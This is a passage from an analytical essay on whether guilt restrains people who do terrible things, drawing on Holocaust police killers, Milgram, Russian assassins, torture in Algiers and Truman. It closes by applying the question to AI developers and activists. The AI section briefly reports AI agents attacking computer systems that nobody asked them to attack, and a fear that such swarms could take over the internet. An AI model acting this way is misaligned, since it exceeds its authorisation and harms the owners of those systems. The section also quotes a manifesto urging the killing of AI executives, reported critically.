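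More men withdrew once the killing began. Some asked a sergeant for other work and got guard duty, while others hid among the trucks. One shot an old woman and could not go on. Another stopped after learning that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German from Kassel. A third lasted until the fourth round, then ran into the forest and vomited. But most kept shooting until dusk.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992; last chapter reprinted in the Montréal Review, 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. He thinks almost all the others were horrified and disgusted, at least at first. If so, horror was a poor predictor of who would refuse, because nearly everyone felt it.

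The men who shot all day at Józefów found later operations much easier. Habituation and drink probably explain some of this, but the men also now spent more of their time forcing Jews onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where other people did the killing out of their sight. In August they deported more than 5,000 people from the town of Parczew in two operations. According to *Ordinary Men*, some of the men remembered Parczew most vividly for having to stand guard all day in a wet meadow.

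The men could still feel ashamed. Later that month, they took part in deporting 11,000 Jews from Międzyrzec, where survivors counted 960 people shot. One captain brought his pregnant bride to watch, and the men were outraged that a woman should see what they were doing. They were ashamed to have her there, but their shame did not help the people they were driving to the trains.

### What Trapp did in September

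Józefów does not show whether Trapp's anguish made him slower or readier to kill, because he was following a specific order. A reprisal two months later is more revealing. After someone killed a German sergeant in the village of Talczyn, headquarters in Lublin ordered the shooting of 200 people. On 26 September Trapp went there himself and chose the victims with the help of the Polish mayor. He picked strangers to the village and people without enough to live on, and one policeman remembered that they shot only "the poorest of the poor". Trapp apparently wanted to antagonise the local population as little as possible.

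By Browning's count, Trapp's men shot 78 Poles, 122 short of his quota. He decided to fill it with Jews from the ghetto in nearby Kock, who had nothing to do with the sergeant's death, and his men shot 180 of them. Trapp had wept at Józefów over an order he felt unable to refuse, but this time he exceeded his orders, killing at least 58 more people than Lublin had demanded.

By this report's test, Trapp's threshold for killing Jews seems to have dropped a long way in eleven weeks. The evidence does not show that anguish lowered it, since he had also grown used to such orders, his superiors expected more killing, and he may have cared much more about Polish farmers than about Jews from the start. But whatever he felt in July did not stop him in September, when he had some freedom to choose.

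Six years later, on 6 July 1948, Trapp had a chance to say whether he felt guilty when a court in the Polish town of Siedlce tried him and three of his men. Jean-Charles Szurek studied the trial records in *Proces Gustava Wilhelma Trappa*. Trapp said that he had considered the order at Talczyn just and that Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, was responsible for it. He claimed that Globocnik had told him to burn the village and kill everyone in it, and that he had therefore saved lives by choosing his victims. Even if that is true, it does not explain why he went to Kock.

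Trapp avoided mentioning the Jews of Kock, and the court did not ask about them, although a priest told it that about 170 Jews were shot there. The court sentenced him to death, mainly for the killings at Talczyn, and Poland executed him that December. Admitting guilt would have been dangerous for him, so we can infer little about his feelings from his silence. His statements sound much more like Himmler than like Walzer's politician.

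One witness, a caretaker from Kielce, also disputed the idea that Trapp was soft. He said Trapp had made Jewish labourers run around a yard until they were exhausted and told children to beat them when the battalion was there earlier in the war. If the caretaker was right, Trapp could be cruel to Jews well before Józefów, and his tears there are weaker evidence that he was a decent man who changed.

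### Horror at murder or at blood

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from the same interrogations. He argued that beliefs about Jews that were common in Germany moved ordinary people to kill, and would have moved millions more in the same position. He rejected explanations that rely mainly on coercion or social pressure.

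The two historians portray Wolfgang Hoffmann, one of Trapp's captains, very differently. Goldhagen opens his book with a letter in which Hoffmann refused to sign a declaration that he and his men would not steal or plunder. Hoffmann wrote that the demand injured his sense of honour and that his men behaved well "from their own free will". Goldhagen sees him as a zealous killer whose conscience did not extend to Jews. In Browning's account, Hoffmann had stomach cramps that the killings probably helped to cause, and he hid them from his superiors because he was afraid of losing his command. Browning interprets the cramps as a bodily reaction against what Hoffmann consciously wanted to do.

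Both portraits could be accurate. A man can be proud of not stealing, as Himmler wanted his officers to be, and also have stomach cramps that he never connects with having done wrong.

Goldhagen accepts that the killing at Józefów shook many of the men, but he attributes this to its gruesomeness. They shot people at point-blank range, and many came away covered in blood and bone. Disgust would explain why the men were much calmer at Parczew, where they put far more people on trains to their deaths than they had shot at Józefów but saw little of the killing. A man who thought it was wrong to murder Jews should have been at least as troubled by the deportations.

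But a man can also believe that killing is wrong and find that belief easier to ignore at a distance. Browning points out that the reservists had grown up before the Nazis came to power and knew other moral standards. He also found no pride among them in achieving a historic mission. Many were bitter about what they had been asked to do at Józefów, and the subject became taboo. This suggests that they did not believe they were doing something good, though it does not establish that they thought they were doing wrong. One admitted that he did not consider until years later that the killing had not been right.

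Much of the dispute is about how far to trust the policemen. Goldhagen discounted statements in which they excused themselves unless other evidence supported them. In an afterword to the 1998 edition of his book, Browning replied that this excludes most of the evidence of reluctance from the start, because a man's account of his own state of mind can seldom be confirmed. He also pointed to the battalion's men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany's political culture but seem to have behaved much like the others.

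The policemen had reasons to distort their accounts. They were talking to prosecutors, and under German law admitting to racial hatred made a murder conviction more likely. The records from Siedlce also suggest that they left things out. Browning, relying on German testimony, describes the Poles shot at Talczyn as men. But villagers told the Polish court about mothers shot with their children, and the court found that about 30 of the roughly 75 victims were children. Since the policemen seem to have left out the children, they could also have exaggerated their own horror.

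The reports that Trapp wept are harder to dismiss. He was dead by the time of the German interrogations, so his former subordinates had little to gain by making him look humane. Because his two captains still despised him as weak and unmilitary, they are unlikely to have invented the weeping to flatter him.

If Goldhagen is right, we can learn little about acknowledged guilt from the battalion, because its men did not accept that the rule against murder protected Jews. Browning's reading makes them more relevant, but even he found little evidence of men who said at the time that the killing was wrong and continued because they thought it necessary. He mostly documents horror, fear of looking weak and a wish not to leave the killing to comrades.

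### Strain in the laboratory

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram created a milder version of the conflict between distress and duty. Volunteers at Yale thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give another person a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an actor who complained, cried out and finally fell silent. About two-thirds of the volunteers in the standard version continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

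Many of Milgram's subjects were distressed as they gave what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 40 men in his first published experiment, 14 had fits of nervous laughter and three had uncontrollable seizures. Others sweated, trembled or begged the experimenter to stop, then pressed the next switch. Each switch required a new decision, so the experiment shows that people can be in great distress about harming someone and still do it again within a minute.

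Milgram thought that protesting could help his volunteers keep giving shocks. A volunteer who said aloud that the shocks were wrong showed himself and the experimenter that he opposed hurting people, and could then go on obeying without seeing himself as cruel. This is closer to acknowledged guilt working as a licence than anything in the Posen speech. But some volunteers protested and then stopped, and Milgram did not prevent a randomly chosen group from protesting for comparison, so he could not tell whether protest made people continue for longer.

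Other versions of Milgram's experiment show that qualms could restrain people. Browning reports that full obedience fell to 40 percent when volunteers could see the victim as well as hear him, and to 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. When volunteers could choose the level of shock, nearly all kept it very low. Some also cheated by giving weaker shocks when the experimenter was out of the room. Similarly, many of the policemen Browning studied avoided shooting infants or people in hiding when nobody was watching, though they could not bring themselves to refuse openly.

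A head of government has no experimenter giving him orders, so his position is more like that of the volunteers who chose the shocks themselves. That is encouraging, but those volunteers had no reason to think that a stronger shock would save anyone. At Talczyn, Trapp had some of a leader's freedom, and he used it to protect most of the villagers and to kill Jews he had not been told to kill.

Milgram argued that people obey because they come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *'Happy to have been of service'* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) argues that many volunteers continued because they believed in the research. The evidence came from a box in Milgram's archive at Yale, which held cards with former volunteers' replies to a questionnaire, according to the American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. A summary in The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible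 Humanity* reports that 44 percent were "very glad" to have taken part and 64 percent had not been bothered at all afterwards. One said he hoped his efforts had been "somewhat useful".

If this is right, a worthy cause can leave people with little guilt even after visible distress. But the volunteers filled in the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake and they had hurt nobody, so they had much less to feel guilty about and could reasonably be pleased that they had helped science. The Psychologist reports this objection from Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who studied interviews recorded immediately after the experiment. In those interviews, volunteers gave a wider range of reasons, and many had trusted the experimenter not to let anyone come to harm.

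Neither set of replies establishes what the volunteers were thinking as they pressed the switches. In *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities*, Gibson warns against treating the archive as the plain truth about what happened. A volunteer who told the experimenter that he had trusted him was speaking to the man who had given the orders, which may have influenced his answer.

### When killing becomes a virtue

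Two theories go further, offering explanations of how people come to think that they ought to kill. In a 2008 paper, Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Rakshi Rath set out five steps: people identify with a group, define others as outside it, see those others as a threat, see their own group as uniquely good, and finally celebrate destroying the others as a defence of what is good. Himmler took most of these steps at Posen when he told his officers that the Jews had wanted to destroy the German people, that killing the Jews was a duty to that people, and that the officers had stayed decent throughout.

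Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated. In their view, violent people usually feel they must hurt or kill to keep their relationships as they should be, for instance by defending the group, punishing disobedience or getting even. A father who beats his son for defying him may hate doing it and still think a good father must do it.

A killer who sees his work as a painful duty can feel pain without doubting that he is right, which would explain why distress so often fails to stop him. He may even feel guiltier about refusing than about shooting, because refusing would let down his comrades, and that guilt would push him towards shooting. One policeman who stayed in line at Józefów said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward, and Browning thinks those who refused seemed to be leaving their share of an unpleasant duty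 to others.

Both theories rely heavily on the reasons violent people give, and people often find a moral reason after they have acted. The battalion also fits the last of the five steps poorly, since most of its men did not celebrate but drank to forget. Walzer's politician does not believe that torture is virtuous, so the theories apply to him only if self-justification gradually persuades him that the order was right. Trapp's statement in 1948 might reflect such a change, although he may have believed it all along.

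### The men who stopped

Cases like these show that people can feel anguish about killing and still kill again. They can't show how often anguish prevents killing, because the people it stops seldom leave a record. Suppose 1,000 men feel sick at their first killing, and 400 of them stop because of it. Prosecutors later charge the 600 who went on. A historian who reads the trial files will find anguish in every one but nobody whom it stopped, and the same would be true if it had stopped ten men or nine hundred.

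Battalion 101 is a partial exception, because prosecutors questioned men who had refused as well as men who had killed. The refusers seldom said they had thought the killing was wrong. Most told their comrades they were "too weak" to shoot, which avoided implying they were "too good" to. Years later, two explained that they had businesses or trades to return to and did not care about promotion in the police. One, a lieutenant who owned a timber firm, added that he had known many Jews through his work.

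Conscience may have mattered more than these answers suggest. Browning notes that the lieutenant did not want prosecutors to use his conduct against the other defendants, and saying that he had refused on principle would have condemned them. So the refusers had a reason to hide their moral objections, and the killers had one to exaggerate their horror.

The risks of refusing were smaller than many killers later claimed. Browning writes that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or lawyer had documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians brought the dire punishment that killers said was inevitable. The historian David Kitterman collected more than a hundred refusals by Germans in a 1988 article and found that few led to serious punishment. In Trapp's battalion, one man who would not shoot got extra guard duty and no promotion. Pressure from comrades may have mattered more. Milgram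 found that 90 percent of volunteers stopped giving shocks when others beside them refused first.

The most relevant men are those who shot someone at Józefów, could not bear it and asked to stop. Their distress restrained them within minutes, although it is hard to know how much of it was guilt. A first refusal can affect later choices as much as a first killing can, partly for reasons unrelated to conscience. Officers wanted "men" with them on later shootings and stopped choosing those they considered weak, which made it easier for those who had asked to stop to stay out.

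The lieutenant with the timber firm had refused to take part before the shooting at Józefów, and he openly showed his disgust. His real name was Heinz Bumann, though Browning calls him Buchmann because of German privacy law. He told Trapp that he would take no further part in actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to, and Trapp protected him by passing such orders to his deputy. Even so, Bumann helped to assemble the villagers at Talczyn, and the court in Siedlce sentenced him to eight years in prison for it. Shortly before he was due to go home in November 1942, while Trapp was away, the Security Police in Łuków ordered him to take part in a shooting, and he led his men to it.

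## Leaders and revolutionaries who accepted guilt: who stopped and who went on

Few of the policemen in Battalion 101 said at the time that the killing was wrong, but some Russian assassins of 1904 and 1905, who had volunteered to kill, said so about their own killings. They belonged to the Combat Organization of the Socialist Revolutionary Party, which attacked ministers and members of the tsar's family. In July 1904 one of them, Yegor Sazonov, threw the bomb that killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve, and his coachman. He wrote to his parents from prison that he had committed "the greatest sin man can commit", and also that he could not have escaped the responsibility. He remained in custody until he killed himself in 1910, so unlike his comrades, he never had to decide whether to kill again.

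### Kaliaev and the children

Ivan Kaliaev, the model for the hero of Camus's play, had taken part in the attack on Plehve. On 2 February 1905, by the Russian calendar, he waited in Moscow to throw a bomb at Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle. He raised his arm as the carriage approached, saw two children and the Grand Duke's wife inside, and walked away. Two days later he killed the Grand Duke and did not try to escape. The widow visited him in his cell, forgave him and asked him to express regret in public. He refused, did not ask for mercy, and was hanged.

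In *The Workshop Of The Revolution*, Steinberg (1953) writes that Kaliaev had asked himself a thousand times whether he could take a life. Steinberg came from the left wing of the same movement and plainly admires him. If the portrait is accurate, Kaliaev is much like the reluctant politician Williams wanted. He killed when he thought he had to and held back when the killing would have gone beyond what he thought necessary.

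His reluctance may not have been the only reason he held back. Kaliaev cited the party line as well as his own scruples, according to Boele's *Introduction* (2019) to a novel by Boris Savinkov, who led the operation. The party chose its targets narrowly, so an assassin who felt no guilt but followed instructions might also have lowered his arm. Much of what we know about Kaliaev's conscience comes from Savinkov, a close friend who published a tribute to his meekness and contrition the year after Kaliaev's death.

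Guilt over Plehve and the coachman also did not keep Kaliaev from joining the next plot. The assassins believed that a killer atoned by dying, either in the attack or on the scaffold, and Kaliaev wrote that someone who carried out the killing and was then executed gave his life twice. He looked forward to execution, so the death penalty could hardly deter him.

Dora Brilliant, who made the bombs for both attacks, shows how this belief could affect someone who survived. Boele writes that she was devastated because she could not atone for the killings with her own blood. She repeatedly asked Savinkov to let her take part in an attack herself, and he always refused. The police arrested her in 1907, and she died in prison two years later. Her guilt over past killings seems to have made her want a more direct part in the next one, because throwing a bomb was the only way she saw to risk her own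 life in return. Boele warns that Savinkov may have exaggerated his portrait of her, and she was fiercely committed to the cause in any case. Still, among these cases, she is the clearest example of guilt pushing someone towards further killing.

Maria Spiridonova killed a general in 1906 and lived to see the revolution. From prison in 1918 she condemned the Bolshevik government for using terror against its own people. In the letter that Steinberg quotes, she still defended assassins who gave up their own lives or freedom, so her protest doesn't show that guilt had turned her against assassination.

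### Savinkov, who went on

Savinkov knew the assassins' outlook well enough to write *Pale Horse* (1909), a novel about the moral torment of killing the Grand Duke, but the torment did not make him stop. When the party disbanded the Combat Organization at the end of 1905, he protested vehemently. The following May he was in Sevastopol preparing to attack an admiral when police arrested him over a different plot. He escaped from prison disguised as a soldier.

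If Savinkov felt the guilt he wrote about, he is a very strong example for critics of the dirty-hands theory. Boele doubts that he saw killing as a moral dilemma, as his comrades did. In Boele's account, Savinkov could enjoy a murder plot as a creative work that called for planning, deceit and disguise. His biographer Richard Spence, whom Boele quotes, says he was willing to kill for the cause but not much interested in dying for it. A writer in The New York Review of Books finds almost no concern in his memoirs for relieving people's suffering.

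Baberowski argues in *A Licence to Kill?* that Savinkov created a personal state of emergency and cast himself as an outcast, and that this role led him to keep killing. This resembles the heroic identity described earlier, in which a person seeks out terrible burdens. But a man can play the outcast without feeling guilty. Savinkov's record is good evidence that someone can write movingly about guilt and keep organising murders, but it gives little support to the claim that guilt was the reason he continued.

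It would also be a mistake to set Kaliaev, who stopped, against Savinkov, who did not. Kaliaev stopped because he was dead.

### A bomb at the gasworks

Walzer's politician faces hidden bombs during a colonial war. Paul Teitgen, the official who oversaw the police in Algiers, faced nearly the same choice in November 1956, during France's war against the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. The police had caught Fernand Iveton, a communist, with a bomb at the gasworks where he worked. They believed there was a second bomb, which might set off the gas tanks and kill thousands, and Iveton would not say where it was. The chief of police pressed Teitgen to have Iveton tortured.

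Teitgen refused. He was a Catholic and a hero of the Resistance, and his captors at Dachau had tortured him nine times. The bomb did not go off, but he recalled, "I trembled the whole afternoon" (quoted in Horne, 2014, *Torture in a Savage War of Peace*).

Teitgen had already refused, so he was presumably trembling for the people near the gasworks. If he had acted on his distress that afternoon, he might well have changed his mind and given the order. He explained his refusal by saying that "if you once get into the torture business, you're lost." He turned down the first request partly because he expected more requests to follow.

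He told this story knowing how it had ended, and might have told it differently if thousands had died. His refusal may not have protected Iveton. According to the introduction to *Algeria 1957* (1957), a letter Iveton wrote while his fate was undecided, his captors tortured him anyway. He had set his bomb, according to the same introduction, to explode when the factory was empty. If so, the police overestimated the danger from at least one of the bombs. France guillotined him in February 1957.

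By then Teitgen had lost control. In January the government had given police powers in Algiers to General Jacques Massu and his 10th Parachute Division. Teitgen went on signing orders that confined about 24,000 suspects to camps, and by his count 3,024 of them disappeared. Paul Aussaresses, who coordinated intelligence for Massu, later said that the army had used these orders to hold prisoners it then killed, and that Teitgen found out only afterwards.

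On 29 March, Teitgen offered his resignation. He wrote that he had failed in his duty and had seen on detainees the marks of tortures he had suffered himself. Robert Lacoste, the minister in charge of Algeria, begged him to stay and keep the letter secret. Teitgen agreed because he thought some oversight was better than none. He kept some authority over detention, and the French government set up a committee to investigate abuses. Horne reports some moderation, but the torture continued, and Teitgen left in September.

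He is the only one of the Algiers officials discussed here who clearly expressed guilt at the time. His guilt made him want to leave, but he stayed in his post for nearly six months because he was persuaded that staying was the lesser evil. He may have saved lives by staying. But he had refused outright in November, and now, with a good reason each day, he was lending the authority of his office to a system he expected to produce war crimes.

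In a submission to the committee that September, Teitgen described how this happens to institutions. He wrote that an action without a legal basis tries to justify itself at any price, and that "with a certain bad conscience, it demands the privilege of exceptional legitimacy". He had seen bad conscience lead officials to ask for an exemption from the rules rather than to stop.

### Massu's regret and Aussaresses's lack of it

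Massu accepted torture and defended it for decades. In a note to his men on 10 March 1957, quoted by Mediapart, he told them to rely on persuasion as far as they could and to use "methods of coercion" when it failed. He later said he had tried the electric generator on himself in his office. Horne points out that he learned little from this about prolonged shocks, or about receiving them without hope of release. The title of Courtauld's interview with him at 86, *We Had to Get Information* (1994), summed up his defence.

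In June 2000 Massu told *Le Monde* that the French could have done without torture and that thinking about Algeria made him sad. That November, in *Le Monde*'s *Torture en Algérie* (2000), he said the French ought to have acted differently, but he did not know how. He thought it would be good if France condemned the practice. He also complained that people had always associated his name with torture, which he had found very hard to live with.

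Florence Beaugé, who interviewed him, writes in *Massu, Aussaresses, Le Pen* (2021) that he had regrets but not the remorse that would have implied guilt, and that until 2000 he had stood by the use of torture without qualms.

Aussaresses had neither regrets nor remorse. He told Beaugé (2000), in *Je me suis résolu à la torture*, that torture had never given him pleasure and that he would do the same again, though he would dislike it. He said he had never tortured anyone personally, but that his hands were not clean because he had killed 24 prisoners himself so that nobody else would have to. He said of such acts, "On ne s'y fait jamais" (one never gets used to them). Walzer's politician could have said much of this, including that his hands were dirty, but Aussaresses would not say that he had done wrong. He thought that neither he nor France had anything to repent of.

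The two men felt differently in 2000, but what they did in 1957 did not clearly differ. Aussaresses said that he reported to Massu every morning and sometimes named a prisoner, looked Massu in the eye and said, "We'll kill him tomorrow." By his account, Massu would grunt, and he took that for a yes. If this is true, Massu, who came to regret torture, approved killings carried out by Aussaresses, who never regretted anything. Aussaresses had a reason to share the blame, though he refused to shelter behind the civilian government. Massu called the killings a matter for Aussaresses's own conscience and said he respected him more for admitting them.

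Massu expressed his regret 43 years later, too late for it to have restrained anyone. It could mean that he had been uneasy all along, but little in his conduct or earlier statements suggests it. He and Aussaresses also admitted that torture had often been unnecessary. Aussaresses said his greatest successes had come without so much as a slap. Massu agreed that with enough time they could usually have managed without torture, but in 1957 neither man was reluctant enough to try to find that time.

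Reluctance did not always last. Pierre Leulliette, a paratrooper who took part in torture against his will, saw his comrades begin reluctantly and continue "whole-heartedly". He was ashamed, but he also felt the horror of the crimes "losing force daily in my mind", and he disliked the change. His is a first-hand account of the fading that researchers have looked for in experiments with jars of pennies.

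Other officers objected early. General Jacques de Bollardière told Massu that his orders violated the respect for human beings on which he had based his life. He asked for a posting back to France and protested in a published letter, for which the army confined him to a fortress for sixty days. Massu said the French had also used torture in Indochina, though less of it, and wondered why Bollardière had not resigned then. Massu was hardly a neutral judge, since Bollardière had denounced him, but if Massu was right, Bollardière had tolerated torture in Indochina before he objected to it in Algeria.

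### Truman after Nagasaki

Harry Truman is the closest example of a leader who did something terrible, was distressed by it and stopped. The July 1945 order, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, was for the air force to drop further atomic bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready. The air force therefore did not need Truman's further approval after Hiroshima, and it dropped the second bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

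The next day General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, Truman told his cabinet that he had called a halt to the atomic attacks. He was horrified at the prospect of another 100,000 deaths, and unhappy about killing "all those kids".

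Waiting also made practical sense, because Japan had offered that day to surrender if it could keep its emperor, and another atomic bomb might have wrecked the negotiations. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*, Groves himself recommended delaying the shipment to give the Japanese government time. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks Groves was trying to take credit afterwards, since records from the time show him hurrying to get the bomb ready. Wellerstein believes Wallace's diary and thinks Truman acted to spare civilians. Truman could easily have had both reasons, and we cannot tell from the diary whether he would have stopped the bombing for the children's sake if Japan had offered nothing.

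Truman's concern for children also had limits. He had restricted the use of atomic bombs, but American bombers still carried out large conventional raids on Japan on 14 August, and such raids killed children too. A general reluctance to kill civilians should have led him to restrict conventional bombing as well.

Even that restriction might not have lasted. On 13 August, officers were still discussing up to seven more atomic bombs, with a good chance of using them by the end of October (The Japan Times, 2016). On 14 August, while he waited for Japan's answer, Truman told a British diplomat "sadly" that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (Unredacted, 2017) includes the conversation and notes that Truman may not have known that no bomb would be available for another week. He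 may only have been venting his impatience to an ally. If he meant it, his horror had given way to sadness within four days and he was ready to go on, but Japan surrendered before he had to decide.

How much of this was guilt depends on what Truman knew beforehand. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Most scholars do not take this at face value, but Wellerstein argues that Truman believed it. In that case he had not knowingly chosen to kill children at Hiroshima, and his order on 10 August was his first informed decision. The order would then show what his limit had been from the start, not how guilt had changed it. If he did know, the order looks much more like guilt restraining him after he had crossed a moral line.

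In a speech in December 1945, Truman called the decision to use the atomic bomb the most terrible a man ever had to make and spoke of "wholesale slaughter", but he also said the bombs had saved lives. He did not say he had done wrong. He did not use atomic bombs in the Korean War, but by then the Soviet Union had its own.

### What sets apart those who stopped

| Person | Reluctance beforehand | Feeling afterwards | Next decision | Another explanation |
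|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliaev | Strong | Accepted that he had sinned | Spared the children, then killed the Grand Duke | Party rules on targets |
| Brilliant | Unknown | Strong guilt | Asked to take part directly | Commitment to the cause |
| Savinkov | Little sign of it | Wrote of torment, perhaps without feeling it | Organised more attacks | Love of adventure |
| Teitgen | Strong | Guilt at failing in his duty | Offered to resign, stayed, then left | Hope of limiting the torture |
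| Massu | Little sign of it | Regret, 43 years later | Continued | Pressure to stop the bombings |
| Aussaresses | Distaste | No regret | Continued | Pressure to stop the bombings |
| Truman | Disputed | Distress | Stopped, then spoke of resuming | Japan's offer to surrender |

Seven people cannot establish much, and these seven are not a representative sample, since people who quietly refuse seldom leave a record. Their situations also differed too much for a fair comparison. The result even depends on which date we use to judge Kaliaev, whose conduct on 2 February supports the case that reluctance restrains people, though it failed to stop him on 4 February.

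Subject to that warning, reluctance before the act seems to restrain people somewhat better than guilt after it. Kaliaev refused when he saw the children, Teitgen when Iveton was in custody, and Bollardière when he received his orders. All three had objected to such acts on principle. Truman's order is the only case here in which guilt afterwards may have stopped someone, and it covers just four days and has another good explanation. Guilt did not stop Brilliant, and Teitgen took six months to leave.

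It would be circular to call a man reluctant only because he refused. But Teitgen's faith and his time in Dachau are independent evidence about him, and Kaliaev had written about the value of a life long before he took one. Both men also had a fixed limit. Kaliaev would not kill children, and Teitgen would not permit torture. Aussaresses, by his own account, disliked killing prisoners and never got used to it, but he had no such limit and his dislike did not stop him. A fixed limit may therefore matter more than the strength of the feeling behind it. To test this, historians would need letters or diaries that officers wrote before they reached Algiers, and would have to judge each man's reluctance without knowing what he later did.

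Even if reluctant people do refuse more often, an organisation can give the work to others. Massu's deputy, Colonel Yves Godard, did not want the paratroopers to do police work. "It's not for us," he said, according to Aussaresses. Massu went ahead and sent for two officers he considered reliable, including Aussaresses.

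## What this means for people who believe they must prevent an AI catastrophe

Some AI developers think their industry works much as Massu's army did. They believe that if cautious people refuse to build a dangerous technology, less cautious people will, so the cautious had better build it themselves. Activists who fear the technology may consider breaking the law or using force to stop the developers, and employees of AI companies may consider breaking promises of confidentiality. All three groups may believe they are preventing something terrible, but they would break different rules, and few of them have said that they did wrong.

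### Developers who build what they fear

The American company Anthropic makes the developers' argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. It concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more thought about whether AI systems matter morally, but it still takes full responsibility for its actions.

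Anthropic goes on to say that if Claude's interests matter for their own sake, and if Claude bears costs because of how Anthropic works, the company apologises "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs". The apology covers only costs that Anthropic did not have to impose, so it differs from the guilt Walzer's politician feels about a wrong he had to do. Anthropic also addresses the apology to its models, although people everywhere would suffer if the bet went wrong.

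People can accept responsibility and regret their circumstances without admitting a wrong, and Anthropic does not say that building AI breaks a moral rule. That depends on whether it is wrong to expose billions of people to a risk they haven't agreed to, when others would probably expose them to a bigger one. A developer who thinks this is wrong and carries on has dirty hands. If he thinks it is acceptable, he has nothing to feel guilty about, and research on guilt is little help in predicting what he will do next.

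### The pledge to pause

Anthropic did make a promise, though, and later withdrew it. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. As quoted by PC Gamer, the original commitment "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

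Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped it would be clear when a model reached a dangerous level, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. The levels were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments moved slowly, and the company thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

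In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI write that they disliked the change at first. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk too high while defending the release will not have the same effect. They came to see the change more favourably because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and promising to publish a risk assessment every three to six months. Finally, the old policy had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it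 would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund also trace how the policy's exceptions grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to reach one of the dangerous levels without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds more only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

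Guilt may have had nothing to do with this apparent fall in the threshold. Anthropic wrote the first version of the policy before it knew how hard the levels would be to measure, and its competitors were getting stronger. It also made each change openly, and had always said it would revise the policy. People who believed the pledge was binding can reasonably feel let down, but there isn't enough evidence to call the change a crossing.

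Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

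That November, Amodei (2026) wrote in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but that its record "validates the overall strategy". He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone can admit to carrying out a plan badly and still think the plan was right, so this falls some way short of admitting guilt. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) sees no explanation of how Amodei would know when to stop.

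Others distrust Amodei's motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before a share sale to a proposal that falls far short of what is needed. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. None of this makes his argument wrong, but when the course someone thinks is best for humanity also makes him rich, he has an unusually strong reason to worry about what Hare called cooking. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

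### Activists

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Police then arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a guard, according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his mental health came up at a court appearance in July, when the judge also scheduled a preliminary hearing. The account of his motives comes from the authorities.

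They say he was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction", a phrase Fortune (2026) quotes from court papers. According to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, the document called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Its author reportedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

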